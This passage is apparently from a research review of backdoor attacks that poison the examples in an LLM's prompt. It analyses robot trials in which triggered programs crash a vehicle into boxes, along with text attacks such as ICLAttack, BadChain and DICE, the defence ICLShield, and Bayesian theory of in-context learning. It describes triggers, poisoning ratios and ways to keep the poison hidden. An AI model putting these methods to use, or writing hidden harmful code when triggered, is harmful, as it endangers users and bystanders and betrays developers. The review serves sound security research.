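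Simulation also makes the last step of the attack easier. VirtualHome can give a program the names and states of the objects in the house, so the program doesn't need a camera to find the blue phone, and glare, bad camera angles and slipping grippers can't interfere. The simulated tests are good evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo can learn the attacker's rule from a prompt and apply it to new instructions, because the LLM's task is the same whether the robot is simulated or real. However, they reveal little about how often a real robot would detect the trigger object.

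### What the success rate depends on

Liu and colleagues then changed one part of the attack at a time and tested each change on the NLVR task. Most of the percentages are consistent with about 105 trials, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The researchers first raised the poisoning ratio from one poisoned demonstration in eight to all eight. The attack success rate and the false attack rate both rose throughout. They suggest that the false attacks come from a shortage of clean demonstrations. This makes sense, because when all eight are poisoned, nothing in the examples links the defect to the trigger word. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to leave many of the demonstrations clean.

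Some faulty programs had nothing to do with the attack. When told to detect and follow a cat, for example, the LLM wrote a program that repeated the same turning and driving steps endlessly. Such errors appeared at a low rate with or without poisoned examples, and Liu and colleagues saw them most often when the ratio was one in eight or lower. They help the attacker a little, because an owner used to occasional odd programs has less reason to suspect sabotage.

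#### Other LLMs and other trigger objects

The attack worked on all three LLMs that Liu and colleagues tried as targets:

| Target LLM | Attack success rate | False attack rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 | 84.8% | 12.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5% | 9.5% | 61.9% |
| Gemini | 94.3% | 19.0% | 59.0% |

They suggest that Gemini, Google's model, was better at in-context learning and so learned the attacker's task too readily, adding the defect even where it didn't belong. If so, more capable models would be easier to attack, but three models are too few to show this. Over 105 trials, attacks on Gemini succeeded only four more times than attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo. Gemini also produced 20 false attacks to GPT-3.5-turbo's 10, but this is evidence against the explanation, because a model that was better at learning from examples should also have learned when to leave the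 defect out.

Changing the trigger object made little difference. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of trials with a kite and 86.7% with a balloon. The average success rate across five different pictures of kites was 86.9%. This fits the design, in which any object in the chosen category can serve as the trigger.

#### The contribution of the search

Liu and colleagues also tested the contest between target and judge separately from the modifiers' step-by-step reasoning.

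| How they prepared the demonstrations | Attack success rate | False attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight drawn at random from the pool | 20.6% | 12.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning alone | 24.8% | 11.4% |
| Contest alone | 78.4% | 10.6% |
| Contest and step-by-step reasoning | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the contest, which adds almost 58 points to the random draw. The reasoning adds another 12 once the contest is in place. Reasoning without the contest adds very little, presumably because the modifier then receives no score to show which of its edits helped.

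The low figure for random demonstrations is harder to reconcile with the other results, because ICLAttack uses no such search and reached 67.2% on the same task with the same LLM. However, its false attack rate was 56.0%, so it achieved this mostly by making the LLM write the defect indiscriminately. This suggests that the search is needed to confine the defect to the intended programs rather than to produce it at all. The random draw may also have included too few poisoned demonstrations. Half of the pool was poisoned, and Liu and colleagues don't report whether they kept the number of poisoned demonstrations at four. If they didn't, some prompts will have contained only one or two.

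It is also unclear what the search improves, because the modifiers may rewrite the task description as well as the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues refer to "our backdoored task description" when they explain the Gemini result. If the description hinted at the attacker's rule, the attack would combine poisoned examples with a poisoned instruction, and an LLM given a rule needs less evidence from examples. No test poisons the demonstrations while keeping the task description clean, so the 90.5% success rate applies to the whole poisoned prompt, and the demonstrations' contribution is unknown.

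### Trials on a small vehicle

The first physical tests used a JetBot, a small open-source vehicle built around an NVIDIA chip. Liu and colleagues wrote about 50 demonstrations for it, each pairing an instruction such as "Turn right and stop in front of the tree" with a program that controls the motors and the camera. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo 12 of these, six of them poisoned. The trigger object was again the helmet dog, this time 122 by 173 millimetres, and it stood outside the lanes of an indoor track.

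The experiments covered three driving scenarios. In the first, the vehicle had to keep to its lane while turning right and passing a traffic light. In the second, it had to follow another vehicle without hitting it, and in the third, it had to park in a space with a barrier gate. The instruction for each scenario contained a different trigger word. Each scenario ran 20 times with a dog present and 20 times without one, for a total of 120 runs.

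| Scenario | Trigger word | Attack successes with the dog | Ordinary failures without the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | "slowly" | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Following a vehicle | "carefully" | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Parking | "gradually" | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In total, the attack succeeded in 57 of the 60 runs with the dog (95%). In the 60 runs without the dog, the vehicle failed 14 times (23%) by leaving the lane, hitting the vehicle ahead or failing to park.

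An ordinary failure rate this high makes the attack figures somewhat harder to interpret. In the lane-keeping scenario, a vehicle leaves its lane whether it drives towards a dog beside the track or just steers badly, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they distinguished the two cases. If they counted every departure as a success, about four of the 20 would have happened anyway. That can't account for the gap between 57 and 14, but the true rate could be lower than 95%.

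The cause of the ordinary failures is also unclear. Every instruction contained a trigger word, so the vehicle was probably executing a defective program even in the runs without the dog. Liu and colleagues report no runs with a clean prompt. The failures could come from the vehicle's steering, from errors in the LLM's programs or from the poison itself, for example because the planted function moves the vehicle slightly differently from the routine it replaces.

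The vehicles also moved slowly in the first two scenarios, at 1 kilometre per hour, or about 28 centimetres per second. This gave the planted function time to check many camera images for the dog, whereas on a road it would have far fewer chances to detect one.

#### Words the attacker didn't choose

Liu and colleagues also tested misspellings of the trigger word "slowly" and words of similar meaning in the lane-keeping scenario. The attack still succeeded in 83% of runs on average with "slow", "slo", "sloly" and "lowly", in 85% with "slower", and in 75% with "tardily". Neither "slower" nor "tardily" appeared in the poisoned demonstrations.

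For comparison, they list 100% for "slowly", 95% for "gradually" and 90% for "carefully". These figures and the clean accuracies match those from the three driving scenarios, so the results for the familiar words probably come from those earlier runs, in which each word was tested in a different scenario. Part of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar words could then be due to the difference between lane keeping and parking.

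The high rates for new words may mean that the LLM learned to associate the defect with slowness, as the attacker intended, or that it learned something looser, such as associating the defect with any instruction that describes a manner of driving. Testing "quickly" or "quietly" would help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report no such test and give no false attack rate for the JetBot. The difference matters to the attacker because a rule that covers every adverb would produce defective programs far more often than planned, giving an inspector more of them to find.

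#### Four other kinds of harm

Liu and colleagues also tested two of the other attacks, shutdown and privacy theft, on the vehicle. The shutdown attack succeeded in 82% of 60 trials across the three scenarios. The privacy attack succeeded 90% of the time, but the researchers don't report the number of trials.

They tested the remaining two attacks on Visual Programming. The attack on availability succeeded in 85.6% of cases. Average processing time rose from 3.1 to 12.3 seconds, and computation rose about 23-fold. An increase that large would show on the computing bill, which makes the attack easier to notice.

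The biased-content attack worked in 8 of 10 images. The same prompt-poisoning method can thus deliver different payloads, as expected, since the LLM's role hardly changes between them.

### Trials on a full-size vehicle

The largest test used a PIXLOOP-Hooke, a commercial chassis for autonomous vehicles with software that lets other programs control its drive and brakes. Liu and colleagues describe the vehicle as a beta version of a commercial autonomous-driving system and withhold the vendor's name because of a confidentiality agreement. They built the link to the LLM themselves, adapting the chassis's functions so that "go straight" in an instruction led to a call that engages the drive, and "stop" to one that applies the brakes. The trial therefore shows that the attack can move a real vehicle through an LLM interface built for research, but not that any product on sale is vulnerable.

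The researchers closed off a stretch of road and placed cardboard boxes next to the vehicle's lane. The instruction was "Go straight slowly and stop behind the box". The picture of the helmet dog was the size of a sheet of A4 paper. They ran ten trials with the picture and ten without it, all in daylight. The vehicle hit the boxes in 8 of the trials with the picture and stopped in time in all ten without it.

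Ten runs leave a lot of room for chance. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with a count, in the sense that a rate outside the range would produce a result at least this extreme, in that direction, less than 2.5% of the time. The calculation is simplest for the runs without the dog. If the true collision rate is $p$, the probability of ten runs without a collision is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives

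$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.31$$

so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 31%. For 8 collisions in 10 runs, the interval goes from about 44% to 97%. The two ranges don't overlap, and if the dog had no effect, all eight collisions would fall in the runs with the dog less than once in a thousand experiments. The trial leaves no serious doubt that the trigger worked. It says very little about whether it would work half the time or nearly always.

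The vehicle's detection records showed Liu and colleagues that it had recognised the dog in 8 of the 10 runs, and it hit the boxes in all 8. In the two runs where the attack failed, the distance and angle prevented the detector from recognising the picture, so the planted function never reached its harmful branch. Both failures therefore came from object detection rather than the LLM, and the simulations could not have tested for this.

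In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle gave a warning and began to brake in the last half second before impact. Liu and colleagues don't identify the system that did this. They point out that half a second is too short for a human driver, who needs about 2.5 seconds to react.

All ten triggered runs used the same instruction, road and boxes. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the LLM wrote a new program for each run. If it wrote one program and the vehicle executed it ten times, the trial tested the camera ten times but the LLM only once. More runs of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the attack performs under other conditions. Estimating how often it would succeed on a road would require varying the instruction, speed, weather, lighting and position of the trigger object, and having the LLM write a new program for each run. The project page by Liu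 and colleagues refers to video recordings of the vehicle trials, which let others check what the vehicles did.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo, Davinci-002 and the early version of Gemini were already dated when the paper appeared in August 2024, and they are several generations old as of December 2026. The success rates are best read as results for models of that period. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Google and promised to release their code on publication. A search found no replications on models from 2025 and 2026. The January 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues describes no other attack on a robot through poisoned demonstrations.

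The closest later experiment is in *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2-72B and Gemma-3-27B) as controllers of simulated four-legged robots. The robot had to find its way out of a room within four minutes. The attacker, who supplies the controller as a service, adds a rule to the hidden instructions that the robot must stop after a certain rare sequence of three movements. Because the trigger is the robot's own recent movements, nothing unusual has to appear in the user's words or in front of the camera.

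The attack succeeded in all ten runs for every combination of robot, room and model except one, where it succeeded in nine. In the one failed run, the robot started so close to the door that it got out before the researchers set off the trigger. In normal operation, the robots usually escaped in eight to ten runs out of ten. Obidov and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the robot failed to get out, so a few of the successes may have been ordinary failures. They also inserted the sequence of movements into the robot's memory by hand, so the results don't show how often it would arise by itself.

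Obidov and colleagues distinguish their method from poisoned demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't replicate the contextual backdoor attack. They gave their models the rule in plain words, whereas the models in the earlier attack had to infer at least part of it from examples. The experiment does show that newer models very reliably follow a hidden conditional rule in a robot's prompt. If the search in the earlier attack wrote some of the rule into the task description, that part of the attack should also work on newer models.

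*From Prompt to Physical Action* adds the condition that any such attack must affect what the robot executes. The paper concerns backdoors in a model's weights, not in its prompt, but the robots in its tests also acted on structured commands from an LLM. When the poison affected only the model's written reasoning, the commands still matched the user's instruction and the robot behaved normally. When the poison affected the commands themselves, the attack succeeded in about 83% of cases. The contextual backdoor attack meets this condition by design, because it poisons the program in each demonstration, and programs are what a code-driven agent executes.

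It is hard to predict from this evidence how a current model would respond to the original attack. Better in-context learning should help a model pick up the attacker's rule from four examples and apply it more precisely. A model that is better at reviewing code might question an unfamiliar function, but it still wouldn't see the harmful code. Newer models also accept much longer prompts, and an attacker would find it harder to poison half the demonstrations if a developer supplied a hundred. Huang and colleagues list the effect of long contexts and of conversations with many turns as an open question. Liu and colleagues didn't test either, since their prompts held eight or 12 demonstrations and each run began with a single instruction.

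## Experiments on language models without a robot

A robot experiment tests the LLM, the planted function, the object detector and the steering together. Text experiments involve only the prompt and the model, so researchers can isolate the effect of changing the examples. The newest models in the experiments below, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-8B, date from 2024, so the percentages are more useful for comparing kinds of poisoning than for predicting how a current model would behave.

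### Triggers in correctly labelled examples

Zhao and colleagues tested their ICLAttack mainly on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that a model has to classify as positive or negative. They put about 12 examples in the prompt and added the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" to between four and six of the negative ones, keeping their correct labels. They then added the same sentence to positive reviews and counted how often the model called them negative.

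They also ran a control in which the new review contained the trigger sentence but the examples in the prompt did not. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, then gave the wrong label 1.0% of the time, compared with 98.7% when the examples were poisoned. For the larger OPT-6.7B, the figures were 2.6% and 99.8%. The trigger sentence has almost no effect on its own, so the poisoned examples must be what makes it work. Accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed.

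The attack worked on models of widely different sizes, with success rates of 98.2% on OPT-66B and 86.6% on Falcon-180B (the numbers in the names are parameters in billions). But success depended heavily on the trigger's position. The 99.8% rate on OPT-6.7B was for a trigger at the end of each text. The rate was 36.2% with the trigger at the start and 19.8% with it in random positions. A trigger at the end is next to the label, so the model may only be repeating a short sequence, the trigger sentence followed by a negative word, without having learned any rule about reviews. The choice of trigger also mattered. The meaningless word "mn", also placed at the end, worked 85.0% of the time on OPT-6.7B but only 23.1% on OPT-30B.

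In a second version, the trigger is the wording that introduces the label. Some negative examples use "This sentence was" where the others use "It was", and the attacker also uses the altered wording for the new review. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time on average across five OPT models, and the user doesn't have to type anything unusual. But it affects every review that goes through the altered template, whatever the user writes, so the attacker decides when it happens.

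Zhao and colleagues also report a 92.7% success rate on GPT-4 for summarising Chinese texts. In that test they changed the example answers and added biased instructions, so the result isn't evidence about poisoned examples with correct labels.

### Changed labels and the examples around them

*DecodingTrust* used the same film reviews but labelled every poisoned example "positive". It varied how many of the 16 examples were poisoned and what kind of clean examples accompanied them. The table gives success rates for two triggers, the meaningless word "cf" and a sentence about watching a 3D film.

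| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | GPT-3.5, "cf" | GPT-4, "cf" | GPT-3.5, sentence | GPT-4, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | Positive and negative | 17% | 11% | 9% | 38% |
| 8 of 16 | All negative | 30% | 89% | 22% | 97% |
| 16 of 16 | None | 55% | 71% | 34% | 73% |

The first two rows have the same poisoning ratio, yet GPT-4's rate for "cf" rises from 11% to 89%, probably because the examples in the second row single out the trigger more clearly. In the first row, the researchers picked the reviews at random, so roughly half of the poisoned ones were positive anyway. Only about four of the 16 examples then show the trigger overriding what the review says, and a model can treat four odd labels as mistakes. In the second row, every review is negative and the eight labeled "positive" are exactly those containing the trigger, so the content of the reviews can't explain the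 label. GPT-4 still classified 95% of ordinary reviews correctly, although the prompt contained no genuinely positive example.

With "cf" as the trigger, poisoning all 16 examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on clean reviews to 76%, from 92% in the first row, while GPT-4's stayed at 94%. Subtler triggers, such as a particular sentence structure or a biblical style, worked less well on both models. When all the examples were poisoned, GPT-4 reached 46% and 54% on these triggers, and GPT-3.5 reached 14% and 29%.

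The order of the examples also made a large difference. GPT-3.5's rate was 6% with the eight poisoned examples at one end of the list and 62% with them at the other. It is unclear which end gave the higher rate, because *DecodingTrust* states that poison works best close to the new review, but its table lists the higher rate for poison placed first.

In the last test, the researchers used the weakest arrangement, the one in the first row, and added a sentence to the task description that named the trigger and the label it should produce. GPT-4's success rate for "cf" rose from 11% to 100%, with no loss of clean accuracy, and GPT-3.5's rose from 17% to 35%. This result is relevant to the contextual backdoor attack because its search may have written part of the attacker's rule into the task description.

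### A false step in a worked solution

*BadChain* poisons examples that contain a question, reasoning steps and an answer. The attacker adds a trigger to the end of the question and one extra step to the reasoning, then changes the answer to match. In one example, the original steps correctly give 6 as the number of trees workers planted, and the extra step multiplies this by 2.1 to get 12.6. The triggers were the characters "@_@" and rare phrases suggested by an LLM, such as "in arcane parlance".

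The researchers tested four models on mathematics, commonsense questions and a letter puzzle. They counted separately how often the model wrote the false step and how often it gave the exact answer the attacker wanted. In *ICLShield*, a paper about defences, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on two smaller models. The table shows results without any defence for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The first four rows are for the phrase triggers.

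| Model | Answers with the false step | Answers the attacker wanted | Clean accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.7% | 90.3% | 91.2% and 91.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.8% | 58.2% | 72.2% and 71.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 74.2% | 42.0% | 59.3% and 47.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 83.2% | 32.8% | 49.6% and 30.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B (Ren and colleagues) | 98.3% | 69.1% | Not reported |
| LLaMA-2-7B (Ren and colleagues) | 86.3% | 8.3% | Not reported |

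The two success rates differ because the attacker's answer is the correct answer times 2.1, so the model has to solve the problem first. LLaMA-2-7B wrote the false step most of the time but seldom had the right answer to multiply. The first column is the better measure of how readily a model follows the poisoned examples, because the second also depends on skill at arithmetic. The last column shows that the attack wasn't always well hidden. *BadChain* describes the loss of clean accuracy as negligible in most cases, but Llama-2-70B lost 19 points.

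The false step was essential to the attack. The researchers compared it with the *DecodingTrust* method, which adds a trigger and changes the final answer but leaves the reasoning alone. That method never succeeded more than 18.3% of the time on any model or task. A written multiplication shows the model exactly how to get from 6 to 12.6, which is hard to infer from the changed answer alone. When the researchers asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant, it described a special operation on the normal result. When the examples lacked the false step, it replied that the phrase seemed to have no significant role. These replies agree with the success rates, although a model's account of its own answers isn't always reliable.

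A common way to improve reasoning is to have the model solve a problem ten times and take the majority answer. This usually made BadChain more effective, with its success rate rising or staying the same in 41 of 48 comparisons. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but BadChain's false step tends to appear in every attempt.

As with ICLAttack, success could depend heavily on the trigger's position. The poisoned examples had the trigger at the end of the question. When the researchers moved it to the middle of the new question, GPT-4's rate on GSM8K fell from 97% to 6%. On the commonsense questions and the letter puzzle, the rate stayed above 90%.

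### Poisoned code examples

Of these text experiments, the attack on code is the closest in subject to a robot's programs, but it works quite differently. In *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2024) imagine a programmer who downloads a tool that picks good examples for each request. Their attack, DICE, is hidden in the tool. When the tool finds a keyword the attacker chose, it renames variables in the examples, trying one name after another until the model's answer changes.

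The model never has to learn the trigger, because the tool checks for it and the model just receives worse examples. DICE therefore isn't an in-context backdoor in the same sense as the other attacks. Its examples are also unusually hard to recognise as poison, because the attack renames only local variables and a developer who ran the code would find that it still works as before.

In one task, the model had to decide whether a function written in C contained a security flaw. With five examples in the prompt, the attack cut the accuracy of StarChat, an open coding model, from 60.3% to 14.6%, and that of CodeLlama from 64.3% to 25.8%. The attack did more damage when the prompt contained more examples, which gave it more names to change. It needed an average of 114 queries to StarChat for each answer it changed. When CodeLlama translated Java into C#, the attack lowered scores for similarity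 to a reference translation by as much as 62%.

DICE needs some access to the model's internals, so for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the researchers reused examples prepared on CodeLlama. The effect was much weaker, with code summarisation scores falling by 3% to 24% and the largest drop on GPT-4.

Ge and colleagues conclude that DICE is particularly effective against better models, because StarChat had higher accuracy than CodeLlama before the attack in most of the classification tests and lost more of it. Their translation results don't support this. With seven examples, StarChat again scored better before the attack, but its scores fell by only 8% while CodeLlama's fell by 62%.

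### Whether stronger models are more vulnerable

*BadChain* and *DecodingTrust* also conclude that stronger models are easier to attack. In the BadChain tests, GPT-4 had both the highest clean accuracy, at 88% averaged over all tasks, and the highest attack success rate, at 97.0%. Llama-2-70B was lowest on both, at 58% and 76.6%. The two models in between don't follow this pattern, since PaLM 2 was less accurate than GPT-3.5 but slightly easier to attack. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 had the higher success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of trigger and arrangement.

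Ren and colleagues' results for ICLAttack without defenses seem to show the opposite. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on OPT-66B, 93.3% on LLaMA-2-7B, 47.6% on LLaMA-3-8B and 7.2% on GPT-4o. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because the attack succeeded only 6.9% of the time on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than GPT-4o. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because the attack succeeded less than half as often on LLaMA-3-8B as on OPT-66B, which is about eight times as large.

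The conflict looks smaller when the results for the GPT models are side by side:

| Poison | Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 or GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with correct labels (ICLAttack) | Film reviews | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Trigger with false labels, mixed clean examples (*DecodingTrust*) | Film reviews | 17% | 11% |
| The same, with only negative clean examples | Film reviews | 30% | 89% |
| Trigger with a false reasoning step (*BadChain*) | Word problems | 77.8% | 99.7% |

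Model versions differ between studies, but the kind of poison clearly matters more than the choice between these models. A plausible explanation is that the honest rule fits all the examples in ICLAttack but not in BadChain. ICLAttack labels every example correctly, so a model that can recognise a negative review can ignore the trigger and still match every label. In BadChain, the honest method does not give the answer shown in the poisoned examples, so a model has to use the trigger to fit them all. Greater capability would then make a model less vulnerable to ICLAttack and more vulnerable to BadChain.

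The best evidence for this comes from two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and the more capable LLaMA-3-8B, because one team tested both attacks on them. ICLAttack's success rate on film reviews fell from 93.3% on LLaMA-2-7B to 47.6% on LLaMA-3-8B, while BadChain inserted its step in word problems more often, rising from 86.3% to 98.3%. However, these results come from different tasks, and the task clearly matters, since BadChain inserted its step in only 29.2% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers to commonsense questions. A proper test would use both kinds of poison on the same task.

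Training to follow instructions probably plays a part too. The OPT models were trained only to continue text, so a repeated pattern strongly influences them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were also trained to carry out the task they are given, which may be why both keep judging the review. The same training makes a model easier to attack when the instruction itself is hostile, as in the *DecodingTrust* test where one added sentence raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4 to 100%.

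The exact figures may also be unreliable. Zhao and colleagues had their open models choose whichever label had the highest probability. Ren and colleagues couldn't see the probabilities for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they may have scored those models differently. Repeating the attack on the same model can also give a very different result. For GPT-Neo-2.7B on film reviews, Zhao and colleagues report 97.9% and Ren and colleagues 33.7%. If two groups' results for the same model can differ by 64 points, the gap between two models in a single test may depend heavily on which examples the researchers used. A low rate on GPT-4o shows that one set of poisoned examples failed, but another set might do better.

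Models that reason at length before they answer are harder to assess. *DarkMind* (2025), which describes a backdoor hidden in the reasoning of customised LLMs, warns that stronger reasoning can increase the risk. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* says the same, but it relies on BadChain for poisoned demonstrations, so it isn't independent evidence. In one BadChain example, however, GPT-4 worked out the attacker's answer, 126%, and then discarded it because a percentage that high made no sense in the question. The researchers had also asked it to interpret the trigger, which may have prompted the closer look. A model that checks its work could catch more of these cases if the poison leads to a result that looks wrong.

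### From text to robot programs

BadChain is a better guide to the contextual backdoor attack than ICLAttack, because a robot program resembles a worked solution more than a label. Programs and worked solutions both consist of several steps, and the attacker adds or replaces one while the rest stay sensible. BadChain's results suggest that a capable model would readily learn to insert the attacker's call.

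In BadChain, the LLM has to solve the problem and then carry out the false step itself, whereas in the robot attack it only has to write a call to the planted function, which then carries out the false step. The comparable BadChain figure is therefore the rate at which models write the false step, which was high even for LLaMA-2-7B. The call also leaves no odd result like 126% for a model to detect when checking its output.

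The triggers transfer less well. BadChain uses rare phrases because a phrase with little connection to the question is easier to tie to a new meaning. A word such as "slowly" already has a meaning that should affect the program, and the model has to learn the attacker's use of it as well. The robot attack still succeeded with "slowly" in the middle of an instruction, a position where some of the text attacks almost stopped working. The text experiments also provide little evidence of how often an attack would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers added the triggers to the test questions, and few people would end a question with "@_@".

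None of these experiments ran a program that the model had written. Even DICE, when it attacked translation between programming languages, measured how closely the output resembled a reference text, not whether the translated program worked. Researchers could still test the LLM's part of the robot attack without a robot by giving a current model the prompts that Liu and colleagues used, with and without the trigger word, and counting how many of its programs call the planted function.

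## Theory of why a few examples can be enough

In the main robot experiments, four poisoned demonstrations were enough to change the programs the model wrote, even though LLMs train on vast amounts of text. One explanation is that demonstrations help a model work out which of the many tasks it already knows the prompt calls for, rather than teaching it a task from scratch. A few clues can be enough for that. The theory of in-context backdoors extends this idea to prompts with clues to two different tasks.

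### Inference about a hidden task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) attributes in-context learning to patterns in the text on which models train. Most documents keep to one subject and form. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The paper calls this hidden pattern the document's concept. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

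Let $S$ be the demonstrations, $x$ the new input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ a concept. In simplified form, the model's prediction is

$$p(y \mid S, x) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid S, x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the prediction the model would make if the concept were known, and $p(\theta \mid S, x)$ is the probability it assigns to that concept given the prompt. Researchers often call this second probability the model's belief in the concept.

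A model's beliefs can shift quickly because the evidence from separate examples multiplies. If each demonstration is ten times as probable under one concept as under a rival, four demonstrations change the odds by a factor of 10,000. Xie and colleagues prove that, as examples accumulate, the weight of every rival concept shrinks towards zero and the model's answer becomes the best possible one. The proof requires the evidence within each example to outweigh the noise from abrupt jumps between unrelated examples.

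The theory also assumes that all the demonstrations share one concept and that this concept appeared in the model's training data. A poisoned prompt may satisfy neither assumption. In a test with small models and synthetic text from five concepts, Xie and colleagues found that in-context learning failed on concepts that were not in the training data. If this held generally, a model couldn't learn a rule that an attacker had just invented.

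Larger models are less limited. In a test discussed in a Stanford AI Lab blog post, GPT-3 learned an arbitrary scheme that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports. The post suggests that a model can combine familiar parts into a new concept. A backdoor rule is such a combination because it joins an ordinary task to an "if this, then that" condition, both of which are common in text and code.

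### Two rules in one prompt

Ren and colleagues applied this account to poisoned prompts. Their dual-learning hypothesis is that the model infers both the real task, $\theta_1$, and the attacker's rule, $\theta_2$, from the same demonstrations, and that its output mixes the two:

$$p(y \mid S, x) = p(y \mid x, \theta_1)\,p(\theta_1 \mid S, x) + p(y \mid x, \theta_2)\,p(\theta_2 \mid S, x)$$

When the input contains the trigger, the real task leads to the correct output and the attacker's rule leads to the attacker's. The probability that the attack succeeds then depends on how strongly the model believes in each, and Ren and colleagues derive an upper bound for it:

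$$p(\text{success}) \le \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{p(\theta_1 \mid S)}{p(\theta_2 \mid S)}$$

$R$ is the belief in the task divided by the belief in the attack. If the two are equal, $R$ is 1 and the bound is one half. By Bayes' rule, $R$ is the product of three factors:

$$R=\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)}\cdot\left(\frac{p(y_t\mid\hat x,\theta_1)}{p(y_t\mid\hat x,\theta_2)}\right)^{m}\cdot\left(\frac{p(y_c\mid x,\theta_1)}{p(y_c\mid x,\theta_2)}\right)^{n}$$

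The first factor is the prior ratio, which measures how much more probable the real task was than the attacker's rule before any demonstrations. The second factor covers the $m$ poisoned examples, each of which pairs a triggered input $\hat x$ with the attacker's output $y_t$. The attacker's rule predicts $y_t$ better than the real task does, so each poisoned example lowers $R$. The third factor covers the $n$ clean examples, whose correct outputs $y_c$ raise $R$ or leave it unchanged.

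An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose the real task starts out 1,000 times as probable as the attacker's rule, each poisoned example multiplies $R$ by 0.1, and each ordinary clean example multiplies it by 1.25.

| Demonstrations | $R$ | Bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 poisoned, 4 clean | 1000 × 0.1⁴ × 1.25⁴ ≈ 0.24 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus 6 ordinary clean examples | 0.24 × 1.25⁶ ≈ 0.93 | 0.52 |
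| The same 8, plus 6 clean examples that resemble the trigger, at 2 each | 0.24 × 2⁶ ≈ 15.6 | 0.06 |

With two poisoned examples instead of four, the bound would be only 0.04, and with three it would be 0.29. Going from two examples to four can therefore turn an attack that is very unlikely to work into one that usually does, even though the model was initially strongly biased toward the real task.

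Ordinary clean examples have little effect because both rules predict them. If the attacker's rule is "do the task as usual, but call this function when the instruction contains 'slowly'", an example about turning left fits that rule and the real task equally well. The clean factor is then exactly 1, and no number of such examples changes $R$. Ren and colleagues get a factor above 1 because their version of the attacker's rule covers only inputs with the trigger. A model following this rule alone would have to guess on all other inputs, so it would predict the correct outputs less well.

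A clean example provides more evidence when the attacker's rule predicts the wrong output for it. The strongest evidence comes from an instruction that contains "slowly" paired with a program that uses only ordinary routines. In the invented example, such a pair might multiply $R$ by 10 and cancel one poisoned demonstration. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't write that pair deliberately, but can look for clean examples that resemble the suspicious ones. ICLShield, the defence by Ren and colleagues, is partly based on this idea.

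### Comparing the formula with the experiments

The formula accounts for an odd result in *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4's jump from 11% to 89% on the trigger "cf" with the same number of poisoned examples. In the weaker setup, the real task already predicted about half of the poisoned labels, so only about four examples counted against it, compared with all eight in the stronger setup. If each example contributes a factor of 0.1, the extra four would make $R$ 10,000 times smaller.

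The theory fits the results less well when all 16 examples are poisoned. Removing the clean examples can't raise $R$, and about eight of the poisoned ones still contradict the real task. The attack should therefore be at least as strong, but its success rate on GPT-4 fell to 71%.

ICLAttack is a harder case because its poisoned examples keep their correct labels, which the real task predicts almost as well as the attacker's rule does. If each poisoned example multiplies $R$ by 0.95, five of them reduce a prior ratio of 1,000 only to about 770. The bound is then roughly 0.001, but the actual success rate on OPT-1.3B was 98.7%. For the bound to approach that rate, the model would have to favour the attacker's rule before any examples were given.

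Part of the problem is that Ren and colleagues simplify their proof by counting only how well each concept predicts the labels once the texts are known. This leaves out that the trigger sentence appears only in negative reviews, which would be a coincidence if the sentence had nothing to do with the label. Xie and colleagues do count evidence from the inputs, so a fuller version of the theory could include it, but the evidence would still be weak. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, each poisoned example would only halve $R$. The simpler explanation, that a small model just repeats the sequence of trigger sentence and negative label, remains plausible.

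Two concepts also cannot explain false attacks, which require at least one more rule, such as "always write the defect" or "write it for any word about manner". Clean demonstrations are strong evidence against "always write the defect", which would explain why Liu and colleagues saw more false attacks as the share of clean demonstrations fell.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a model of belief with any number of competing hypotheses and proposes that more complex hypotheses need more evidence. If that holds for backdoors, an attacker's rule with a narrow condition would need more evidence than a simpler rule, and the attacker would need clean examples to provide it.

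### Weak points in the bound

Ren and colleagues derive the bound by assuming that each concept produces its intended output with certainty. This assumption conflicts with their formula for $R$. If the real task never produces a wrong label, a poisoned example with a wrong label has probability zero under that task, so a single one would reduce $R$ to zero, however many clean examples the prompt contained.

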